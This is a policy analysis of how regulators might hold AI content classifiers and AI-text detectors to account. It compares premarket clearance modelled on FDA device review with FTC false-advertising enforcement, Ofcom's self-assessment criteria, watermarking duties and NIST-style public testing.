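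A regulator of classifiers would start with no guidance. If it graded each stated use separately, nearly every early applicant would be the first for its use. Delay would also harm classifier developers more than device makers, because a developer might need to replace the version under review before the regulator had decided on it. A rival could imitate a cleared classifier in weeks by training its own model on the classifier's outputs, whereas a rival device maker needs a factory. Each developer would therefore have a reason to let someone else apply first. The regulator could weaken that reason by publishing the studies it expects for the most common uses before the requirement takes effect. But guidance written before the regulator has handled any applications will contain mistakes, and developers will design their studies around them.

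### Earlier access or better information

Testing delays good products as well as bad ones. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimates when the delay is worth it, using hospital data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, the tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. European certifiers required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large trial.

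| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in Europe | 85% |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 | 1,313 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe. But European doctors also learned from the American trials. Their use of stents in those trials increased and became steadier, while their use of other stents did neither.

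Grennan and Town then modelled how doctors choose stents and simulated trials of different lengths. The combined benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials lasted 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which is close to what the FDA required. Such a rule would have raised that benefit in Europe by 3.9% to 6.3%, or by 1.0% to 2.7% after allowing for what European doctors already learned from American trials. Manufacturers probably would not have done the extra testing voluntarily, because it often cost them more than they gained from it.

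The result depends heavily on the product. If the quality of new stents had been half as uncertain, further testing would have brought almost no benefit. If trials had produced information five times as fast, the best trial length would have fallen to 9 to 11 months and the gain would have risen to between 12.6% and 14.5%. Classifiers look like good candidates for short, compulsory tests because their quality varies widely and a busy chatbot produces enough conversations for a study in days. The guard models caught between 20% and 86% of harmful prompts at the same false positive rate. Information about classifiers also goes out of date sooner, which is another reason to keep the test short.

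Under the model, it is also better to replace premarket trials with monitoring after sale, but only if monitoring is about as informative as a trial. Grennan and Town found that doctors learned practically nothing about stents from ordinary use. A deployer can find false flags in its logs every day but hardly any misses, so a regulator could relax premarket testing of specificity more safely than testing of sensitivity.

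The study cannot show what happens without any review, because Europe and the United States both tested stents for safety. Its findings may also apply less well to essay detectors, because the stent buyers were specialists who follow research closely, unlike most schools that buy detectors.

### When the FDA relaxed its requirements

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happened after the FDA moved established device types to a lower risk class, compared with similar types that it did not move.

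| Change | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms | Up 600%, from 0.1 a year per device type | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The last result is surprising, since products that no longer needed review apparently became safer. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. Manufacturers of class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules, but lost that defence when their products moved to class I.

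In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler raised a problem with the safety figures in an earlier version of the study. The FDA's adverse event database expanded greatly in the 1990s, adding reports from hospitals in 1991 and from manufacturers in 1996, around the time of many of the moves to class I. Earlier counts are therefore a poor baseline. Rogers found a similar improvement in events per procedure, but could calculate this for only 15 device types.

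The FDA had also chosen device types it considered relatively safe, and most were old. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from class III to class II stops making harm worse once the type has been on the market for about 30 years, and that the figure for a move from class II to class I is 63 years. No AI classifier is nearly that old, and people trying to evade classifiers keep finding new ways to make them fail. The safety results therefore support relaxing the rules for a use once its failures are well understood, but not exempting new uses from the start. The effect on market entry probably applies better to AI classifiers, because copying software costs almost nothing and review would therefore make up a larger share of a new firm's costs.

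### What developers would do better

A developer that spends heavily on testing today gains little from it, because buyers can't distinguish its evidence from advertising claims. If two developers both advertise "99% accuracy" for their essay detectors, but one detector wrongly flags ten times as many honest students, a university has no easy way to tell which one it is. A clearance requirement would make both developers pay for evidence and give both a reason to collect difficult test data before the reviewer asked for it.

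Published results can influence rivals as well as buyers. When the FDA ended its summary reporting programme in 2019, it released the reports that device makers had kept out of its public database. Cunningham and Kao (2024), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that the disclosure changed the pace and direction of later innovation.

These benefits depend on what the regulator publishes. A buyer can learn from clearance alone only that a product passed, and hospitals often cannot compare cleared devices. Clearance alone also gives a developer no reason to improve a classifier that already meets the goal. If every developer had to publish its error rates on the same test, a developer could win customers by having the better product.

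### Narrowing the claim

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people at imminent risk each day write in English as a second language. The suicide-risk classifier catches 60% of them and 90% of the other 800. That is 840 people, a sensitivity of 84%, which falls short of a goal of 85%. The developer could improve the classifier for second-language writers, or it could restrict the intended use to native speakers, report 90% and pass. The chatbot company can't tell who is a native speaker, so it would run the classifier on everyone and still miss the same people.

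A developer could also avoid review by describing the product as software that "sorts conversations for quality checks". Makers of wellness products already have a similar incentive not to name diseases.

Narrow claims are often honest and useful. If a classifier does not work in Spanish, its intended use should exclude Spanish. The regulator could accept only exclusions that a deployer can apply, such as a language or a type of service. It could also assign the risk class according to how customers use the product. The developer would then have to monitor its customers, and might stop selling to small ones because monitoring them was not worth the effort. If the rule covered only uses that the developer knew about, developers would avoid asking customers how they use the product.

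### Tuning to the test and freezing the product

A classifier developer can make 20 versions of a classifier at little cost and submit them all, which a stent manufacturer can't do with stents. A classifier whose true performance exactly equals the goal has about a 2.5% chance of passing a well-designed study. If the developer tries 20 equally good versions on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The regulator should therefore count every attempt and require stronger evidence after each failure.

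An independent tester could hold a hidden test set for all products with the same intended use. This would prevent developers from choosing easy data and would spread the cost among them. Labelling 28,000 conversations twice, at two minutes each, takes almost 1,900 hours, so ten developers sharing the set would each pay for about 190. But if every developer aims at the same test, their classifiers may all miss the same kinds of content. The tester would need to keep replacing items. A shared set is also harder to arrange for private conversations than for essays.

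Review can also lead developers to delay releasing improvements. Suppose a developer could raise the suicide-risk classifier's sensitivity by half a percentage point every month, but submits only one update a year to avoid repeated reviews. Sensitivity would then be 2.75 points lower on average than with monthly updates, and the service would miss about 27 more people a day, or 10,000 a year.

A change control plan would remove most of this delay for planned updates. For new products, the regulator could grant provisional clearance after a small study and let it expire automatically after, say, six months unless the developer completed a full study. The public would bear the risk of weaker evidence until then. The automatic expiry matters because regulators find it hard to remove a product that people already depend on, and a developer that expected an extension would have little reason to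 finish its study.

### The advantage of size

A validation study costs about the same however many customers a classifier has. If clearance costs $600,000, a vendor whose essay detector covers 3 million students pays 20 cents per student, while one that covers 30,000 pays $20. The smaller vendor may be unable to match its rival's price even if its detector is better.

Device makers' experience suggests that this is a serious problem. After the FDA moved devices from class III to class II, Rogers found that submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most. Rogers also cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms, in which FDA requirements cost an average of $24 million for a 510(k) product and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval. The survey figures come from companies with an interest in lighter rules,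 and a classifier study would not need patients or surgeons.

Clearance may also help an unknown firm, provided it can afford the test. Without clearance, a cautious university will probably buy from a famous company. A good result on the same test its competitors take would give the newcomer evidence to show the university.

Lower fees for small firms, which the FDA already offers, address only a small part of the cost, because most of it comes from producing the evidence. Shared test sets and clear guidance would help more. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* identifies lack of knowledge as an obstacle to market entry under European law, especially for start-ups. Taxpayers or larger applicants would have to fund this help. Large firms might also create small subsidiaries to qualify for it, though Rogers found only one subsidiary among 20 spinal implant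 makers that entered the market after the FDA relaxed its rules.

Free classifiers need different treatment. Meta lets anyone download Llama Guard, and a university laboratory might release a classifier for a language that no company serves. Neither classifier brings in sales revenue to cover the cost of clearance, so a strict rule could lead developers to stop publishing them. An exemption for small non-profit developers would not cover Meta, but exempting all free products would let any large company avoid review by giving its classifier away and charging for something else.

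A better rule would exempt publication and regulate use. Anyone could release a classifier, but a company that used it for a class II or III purpose would need clearance for that purpose. The drawback is that 50 companies might each have to test the same model. Letting later companies rely on the first company's study would avoid this, but then every company would wait for another to pay. For the most popular open models, a publicly funded test would probably be cheaper overall.

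### When a weak safeguard becomes illegal

The most dangerous incentive concerns safeguards that companies run voluntarily. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes, the company's filter stops 60% of them, and the regulator sets a goal of 85%.

| Rule | What the company does | Requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Runs its existing filter | 600 |
| A filter needs clearance, but nobody has to have one | Switches the filter off | 0 |
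| The same rule | Builds a filter that stops 90% | 900 |
| The chatbot must have a filter, and provisional clearance is available | Runs the old filter while building a better one | 600, then 900 |

If a rule covers only classifiers, the company can comply by not having one. If many similar companies faced this choice, more than two thirds of them would have to build the better filter for the rule to stop more requests than having no rule would. A clearance requirement could therefore reduce safety even if every cleared filter were excellent.

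A weak filter can be worse than none. It may flag so many innocent people that it does more harm than good. A company may also release a model because it has the filter, when it would otherwise have held the model back. If the filter blocks 60% of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers the other 400, which no chatbot would have answered without the release.

European law recently created a similar test of how companies respond. A temporary exception to EU privacy rules had allowed messaging services to scan for child abuse material. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, so the exception expired after April 3, 2026. Companies could then no longer be sure that scanning was legal, although the law did not expressly forbid it.

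Reports of abuse from accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks during an earlier period of uncertainty in 2020, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026). The foundation used the figure as a warning while campaigning for a permanent law. In 2026, however, Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had announced they would continue scanning. Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) found in June that Germany's federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month. The derogation returned on July 31 and lasts until April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that it does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps.

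The effect of legal doubt seems to depend on whether a few large companies will take the risk. A clearance rule would make that risk harder to take, because running an uncleared filter would plainly be illegal.

The surest answer is to require a safeguard wherever its absence could lead to grave harm, and to require that safeguard to meet the clearance standard. But small services would then have to buy a filter or close, and if no product met the standard, the regulator would have to either accept a weak one or shut down the service. An American law covering filters that enforce a platform's views about acceptable speech would also have to satisfy the First Amendment.

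Where safeguards are not required, a voluntary one could face a lighter test. A miss usually leaves people no worse off than they would be without the filter, but a false positive causes a harm that the filter itself introduces. The regulator could therefore let a company register a filter and run it without clearance if it met a limit on false positives, whose rate costs less to test than the miss rate. The company could not advertise the filter as cleared or use it to meet a legal duty. Some buyers would still mistake registration for approval.

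### Should clearance protect a developer from lawsuits?

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a device blocks many state-law claims against its manufacturer. Devices cleared through 510(k) generally get less protection. A classifier developer would want the stronger protection of premarket approval, because even a cleared suicide-risk classifier with 90% sensitivity would miss 100 of every 1,000 at-risk people it screened each day, and any of those misses could lead to a lawsuit.

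Lawsuits discourage new products. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending major lawsuits over one type of product, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and the effect disappeared soon after it ended. Other types of product were not affected. Devices that firms introduced during or after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

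Protection from lawsuits has the opposite risks. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after *Riegel*, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with liability having shifted from manufacturers to doctors. In Rogers's data, the safety gains after devices moved to class I were concentrated among large firms, which have more to lose in court. Safety did not change when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers already had no protection from lawsuits.

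Lawsuits already put little pressure on the developers of many classifiers. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts and over decisions to remove them. A student wrongly accused on the basis of a detector's result has no contract with its developer and would more likely sue the university. Complete immunity for cleared products would remove much of the remaining pressure, and once a product was cleared, its developer would have less reason to fix a fault it discovered later.

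Narrower protection would be more sensible. Clearance could bar a plaintiff from arguing that the approved error rate was too high, provided the developer had stayed within that rate and reported errors honestly. It would not protect a developer that hid test results, promoted an uncleared use or ignored a known fault. Provisional clearance should carry no protection, because the evidence behind it is incomplete. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation* (2026) similarly proposes weaker legal protection for devices in the FDA's breakthrough programme.

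Under this compromise, the family of someone who died after a miss within the approved rate might receive nothing from the developer. A small firm with few assets can also go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Rogers suggests requiring such firms to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety. The premium for a new kind of classifier with no claims history could be high enough to keep a small developer out of the market.

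## Other ways to hold accuracy claims to account

Clearance is expensive, and it keeps good classifiers as well as bad ones off the market during review. Governments also have less burdensome options. They can punish false advertising, publish criteria that companies can use to assess themselves, order AI companies to provide detection tools, or test products and publish the results.

### Punishing false claims

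The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive commercial practices. It treats a claim about a product's performance as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for the claim when making it. The FTC can therefore win a case over a classifier's claimed accuracy by showing that the seller lacked adequate evidence, without establishing how accurate the classifier is.

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text for $49 a month. It advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and was trained on material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained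 it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, and Workado never tested the detector on that. The students had also published results for a non-academic mix of human and AI writing, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

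The FTC's description of the detector as barely better than a coin toss is true only of its sensitivity, the share of AI texts it flags. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and 53.2% sensitivity came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector left about 96% of the human texts unflagged (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). It would still have wrongly flagged about 1 human text in 25, though a coin toss would have flagged half.

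The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) sets out the terms of the settlement, which cover any Workado product that claims to detect AI-made text, images or video:

- Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them.
- It must keep that evidence, and within a day of making a claim it must post a description of the evidence on the product's web page.
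- It must email eligible customers about the settlement.
- It must send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then each year for three more.
- The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

The FTC says its commissioners voted 3-0 in August 2025 to approve the final order against Workado. The order includes no fine or refunds. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but each violation of the order could cost Workado more than $50,000.

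A clearance reviewer would probably have rejected this detector from the paperwork alone, because it was intended for marketing copy but tested on research abstracts. The FTC's complaint covers advertisements that ran from November 2022 to June 2024, but the agency did not announce the case until April 2025, ten months after they ended. Customers received an email, but the order provided nothing for people whose writing was wrongly flagged when someone else ran it through the detector.

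The order also lets Workado sell a detector that misses half of all AI text, as long as it advertises the product honestly. And a rule about accuracy claims doesn't apply to a company that makes none. If a chatbot company runs its own suicide-risk classifier and never publishes an accuracy figure, it hasn't deceived anyone about the classifier's accuracy, even if the classifier misses many people at risk.

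### Self-assessment against published criteria

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that certain larger platforms look for "proactive technology", software that finds illegal content without waiting for a user to report it. The proposal covered harms including child abuse images, grooming, fraud and the encouragement of suicide. Each platform would judge for itself whether any software met the proposal's criteria, and use it if so. It would also have to check its existing tools against those criteria. Ofcom would not have to accredit the tools first, as it must for a Technology Notice.

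Under Schedule 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias such software is before recommending it in a code of practice. Ofcom may then refer to any existing technical standards or write its own principles.

It wrote principles. A platform would have to evaluate the software with "appropriate" measures of performance and set it up so that it "strikes an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In choosing that balance, the platform would consider four matters:

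1. how much risk the service carries and how common the illegal content is on it
2. what share of the flagged content is a false positive
3. how well the platform's other checks catch those false positives
4. for child abuse and grooming, the importance of sending few false reports to the police

People would have to review an "appropriate proportion" of what the software flagged.

In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith objects that these are factors to consider, and that no platform could fail them. Ofcom named no acceptable rate of false positives. In its draft guidance, Ofcom said that a platform may conclude that a tool is unsuitable if false positives are "consistently high". Smith also notes that if people review only a proportion of the flagged posts, other software could apparently decide the rest.

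The thresholds considered earlier for the suicide-risk classifier show how much discretion this leaves platforms. Suppose two platforms each receive a million posts a day, including 1,000 that encourage suicide. One chooses a threshold that catches 950 of these and wrongly flags 49,950 other posts. The other's threshold catches 800 and wrongly flags 999. Both platforms could write a sensible memo covering all four matters, yet users of the first would be 50 times as likely to have a lawful post flagged. Ofcom accepted that its flexibility "could lead to significant variation in impact on users' freedom of expression".

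Smith argues that European human rights law allows a restriction on speech only if people can reasonably foresee how it will apply. Users can't foresee this if each platform picks its own error rate, and a court can't decide whether the interference is proportionate without knowing how large it may be. Smith concedes that Ofcom is in a difficult position because it must also avoid prescribing particular technology. But a maximum false positive rate for each type of content would not prescribe any technology, because platforms could choose how to meet it.

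Ofcom's final decision, published on November 16, 2026, is much narrower. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends that certain services use software that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Martin reports that the measure applies only to content that users share publicly and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. Ofcom dropped automatic fraud detection, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images. It had also considered including keyword matching for fraud in its first code, but left it out. It will consult on a wider range of harms next spring.

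The most effective check on accuracy in this episode was Ofcom's judgement about whole categories of tool. Because of that judgement, Ofcom did not require platforms to install fraud detectors it did not trust. But judging whole categories can't separate a good image classifier from a bad one. The platform still has to do that, and it has reasons to be lenient, since a stricter evaluation costs money and might force it to replace a tool it already uses.

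One real strength of self-assessment is that the platform can test a tool on its own material. A company that had tried Workado's detector on a few hundred pieces of its own marketing copy would have found the problem in an afternoon. Ofcom could build on this by asking platforms for the numbers behind each decision. Its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, on hash matching for intimate images, already tells platforms to assign reviewers based on documented performance evidence and to adjust as the pattern of errors changes.

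### Duties to provide detection or marking tools

Lawmakers can also place requirements on the companies whose models produce the content. California and the European Union both did so from August 2026. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that California state senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the approach.

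The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 originally covered companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. Each had to offer the public a free tool for checking whether its own system had made or altered a piece of content. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the duties apply to images, video and audio. They don't apply to text, so they wouldn't help a university check essays.

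The Act sets no accuracy requirement for the tool. *California § 22757.2* (Counsel Stack, 2024) lists the conditions the tool must meet, including that it be publicly accessible and show any data it finds about the system that made the content. The closest the Act comes to a performance rule is requiring the company to collect users' comments on how well the tool works and consider them in "any attempt to improve the efficacy of the tool" (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*). That clause doesn't require the company to attempt any improvement.

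Because each tool recognises only one company's output, a person with a suspicious photo has to try several. If ten tools each wrongly flag 1% of genuine photos, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a genuine photo is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If no tool flags a photo, it may still come from an eleventh system. A regulator who wanted these tools to be useful together would need to set each tool's false positive limit well below what seems tolerable for a tool used alone.

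The Act's most basic requirement is that a detection tool exist. On August 18, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California’s AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that detection tools were missing as the law took effect. Six weeks later, SB 1000, the legislature's rewrite of the Act, became law and took effect at once. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 changed the detection duties and removed the threshold of a million users, so even a small developer with a publicly accessible system may now have to comply.

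The European duty is broader in that it covers text. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. This sets a quality standard without a numerical threshold, and a provider whose marks disappear after light editing could argue that nothing better was feasible.

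Anthropic responded by watermarking the text that Claude writes. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) explains the general method. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and the provider slightly biases the choice in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can check whether a text follows the pattern more often than expected by chance.

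A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated in advance, which is a major advantage over a classifier. In a simplified scheme, a key marks half of all possible words as favoured at each step. Someone who doesn't know the key will use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word text. The chance of using 130 or more is below 1 in 50,000 for any such writer, including one whose first language isn't English. In a 50-word text, a similar proportion (33 or more) would occur by chance about once in 60 texts. Repeated phrases make real text less random than this, so a provider should still test the detector on human writing.

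The misses are harder to predict, because editing can remove the watermark and a student who wants to cheat will choose a model without one. An honest student who used a watermarked model to fix some grammar may be caught. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who thinks the EU overestimated the danger of deepfakes, similarly complains that a watermark reduces many different uses of AI to a yes or no. Even a perfectly accurate detector would have this problem, because it is a problem of intended use.

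Duties of this kind are no use for classifiers of harmful content, because a mark does not help a platform judge whether an image is illegal.

### Repeated public testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory of the US government, has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. The method is simple:

1. NIST publishes a technical format, and developers who want to take part send in their software as compiled code.
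2. NIST runs the software on its own computers, on photographs that the developers never see.
3. It sets each product's threshold to give the same rate of false matches, then compares how many true matches the products miss.
4. It publishes the results under the developers' names and keeps adding new submissions.

Participation in NIST's face recognition tests is voluntary and free, and there is no pass mark. In its main test of one-to-one matching, NIST has limited developers to one submission every four months, which makes it hard to tune a product to the hidden photographs by trial and error.

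The tests have found things that buyers could not have learned from advertisements. In 2019, NIST examined 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others. American-made algorithms had high false match rates for Asian and African American faces, but some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap for Asian faces. The gap was therefore avoidable, and buyers could choose a product without it.

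Repeating a test also shows how accuracy changes over time. In 2018, NIST reported that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a very large collection of photographs, down from 4% four years earlier.

NIST has applied the method to software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, which websites use to keep children out. Its first results, released in May 2024, covered six algorithms tested on about 11.5 million photographs. On visa photographs, the typical error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years for the best algorithm in 2014. That error is too large to separate 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, so NIST also measured what happens when anyone who looks younger than 25 must show identification, which is closer to how a website would use the software.

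Public results also make false advertising easier to punish. In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had claimed that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. The agency's complaint cited NIST's tests, in which the company's algorithms were not in the top hundred. In Workado's case the FTC had to rely on results that students happened to have posted.

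### Could a public tester do the same for content classifiers?

Face recognition suits this method unusually well. The government already lawfully holds millions of photographs, its records show whose face is in each one, and most people aren't trying to defeat the software. Content classifiers differ on all three points, though some differ much less than others.

Detectors of AI-written text are the best candidates for repeated testing, because a tester can produce new texts of known origin for every round. In 2024, NIST began running evaluations that test text generators and detectors against each other. With 1,000 texts from each new language model, a tester could easily see a detector's sensitivity fall from 98% to 90%, since the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Universities could learn within weeks that a new version of a popular chatbot had made their detector unreliable.

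Guard models are harder to test. Many run only on the developer's servers, so sending a test item to the model also reveals it to the developer. The tester would have to retire each item after one use or persuade the developer to hand over the model. Meta's Llama Guard and other open models avoid this problem because testers can run them on their own computers. Testing whether a model resists evasion is also difficult, because the tester would have to pay people to keep inventing new ways to evade it.

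A public tester could at least measure false positives for classifiers that detect child abuse images. Developers would reasonably object to their ranking in categories such as "hateful" if they had built their classifiers to follow different rules from the tester's.

Voluntary testing also lets a developer submit its best prototype and sell a cheaper version, or skip the test if it expects a poor result. A regulator could require the submitted version to match the one on sale and tell buyers which developers declined testing. Public bodies could also refuse to buy untested products, which would give developers a strong reason to take part while keeping those products legal to sell.

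The cost would be moderate. A test of essay detectors should cost less than the independent testing whose cost PUBLIC estimated for Ofcom, because it would not need a secure site for illegal images. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, whereas under a clearance requirement developers bear most of it.

### Comparing them with clearance

Suppose the chatbot company's suicide-risk classifier finds only 60% of the people at imminent risk. The FTC would have no advertisement to challenge. Under criteria like Ofcom's, the company might discover the fault if it chose to label enough unflagged conversations. That labeling is the most expensive part of the test and the easiest to leave out. A marking duty would be irrelevant. A public tester could run the classifier on artificial conversations. A very bad result would be informative, but a good one would be weak evidence about real people in a crisis.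 Only clearance would make the company measure its misses on real, private conversations before relying on the classifier.

The essay detector is different because its test material is cheap, the correct answers are known with certainty, and its developer advertises. Public testing backed by the FTC could therefore do most of what clearance does, and would detect a decline in accuracy sooner.

| Instrument | When it acts | Main cost | Who produces the evidence | Detects misses? | Detects false flags? | Detects later decline? |
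|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing false claims | After the claim appears, often years later | Investigations; little for honest firms | The developer, for its own claims | Only if a claim covers them | Only if a claim covers them | Only if the developer keeps repeating an outdated claim |
| Self-assessment against criteria | Before and during use | Each platform's own evaluation | The platform | If it samples unflagged items | Yes, if people review flags | If it repeats the evaluation |
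| Duty to provide detection or marking tools | When the AI system is available to the public | Building and running the tool | Nobody, under the present laws | No | No | No |
| Repeated public testing | At intervals, usually after release | Test data and staff, mostly at public expense | An independent tester | Yes, in the test material | Yes, in the test material | Yes, if the material is new |
| Clearance | Before use | A full study, the review and the delay | The developer, preferably through an independent tester | Yes | Yes | Only with monitoring after release |
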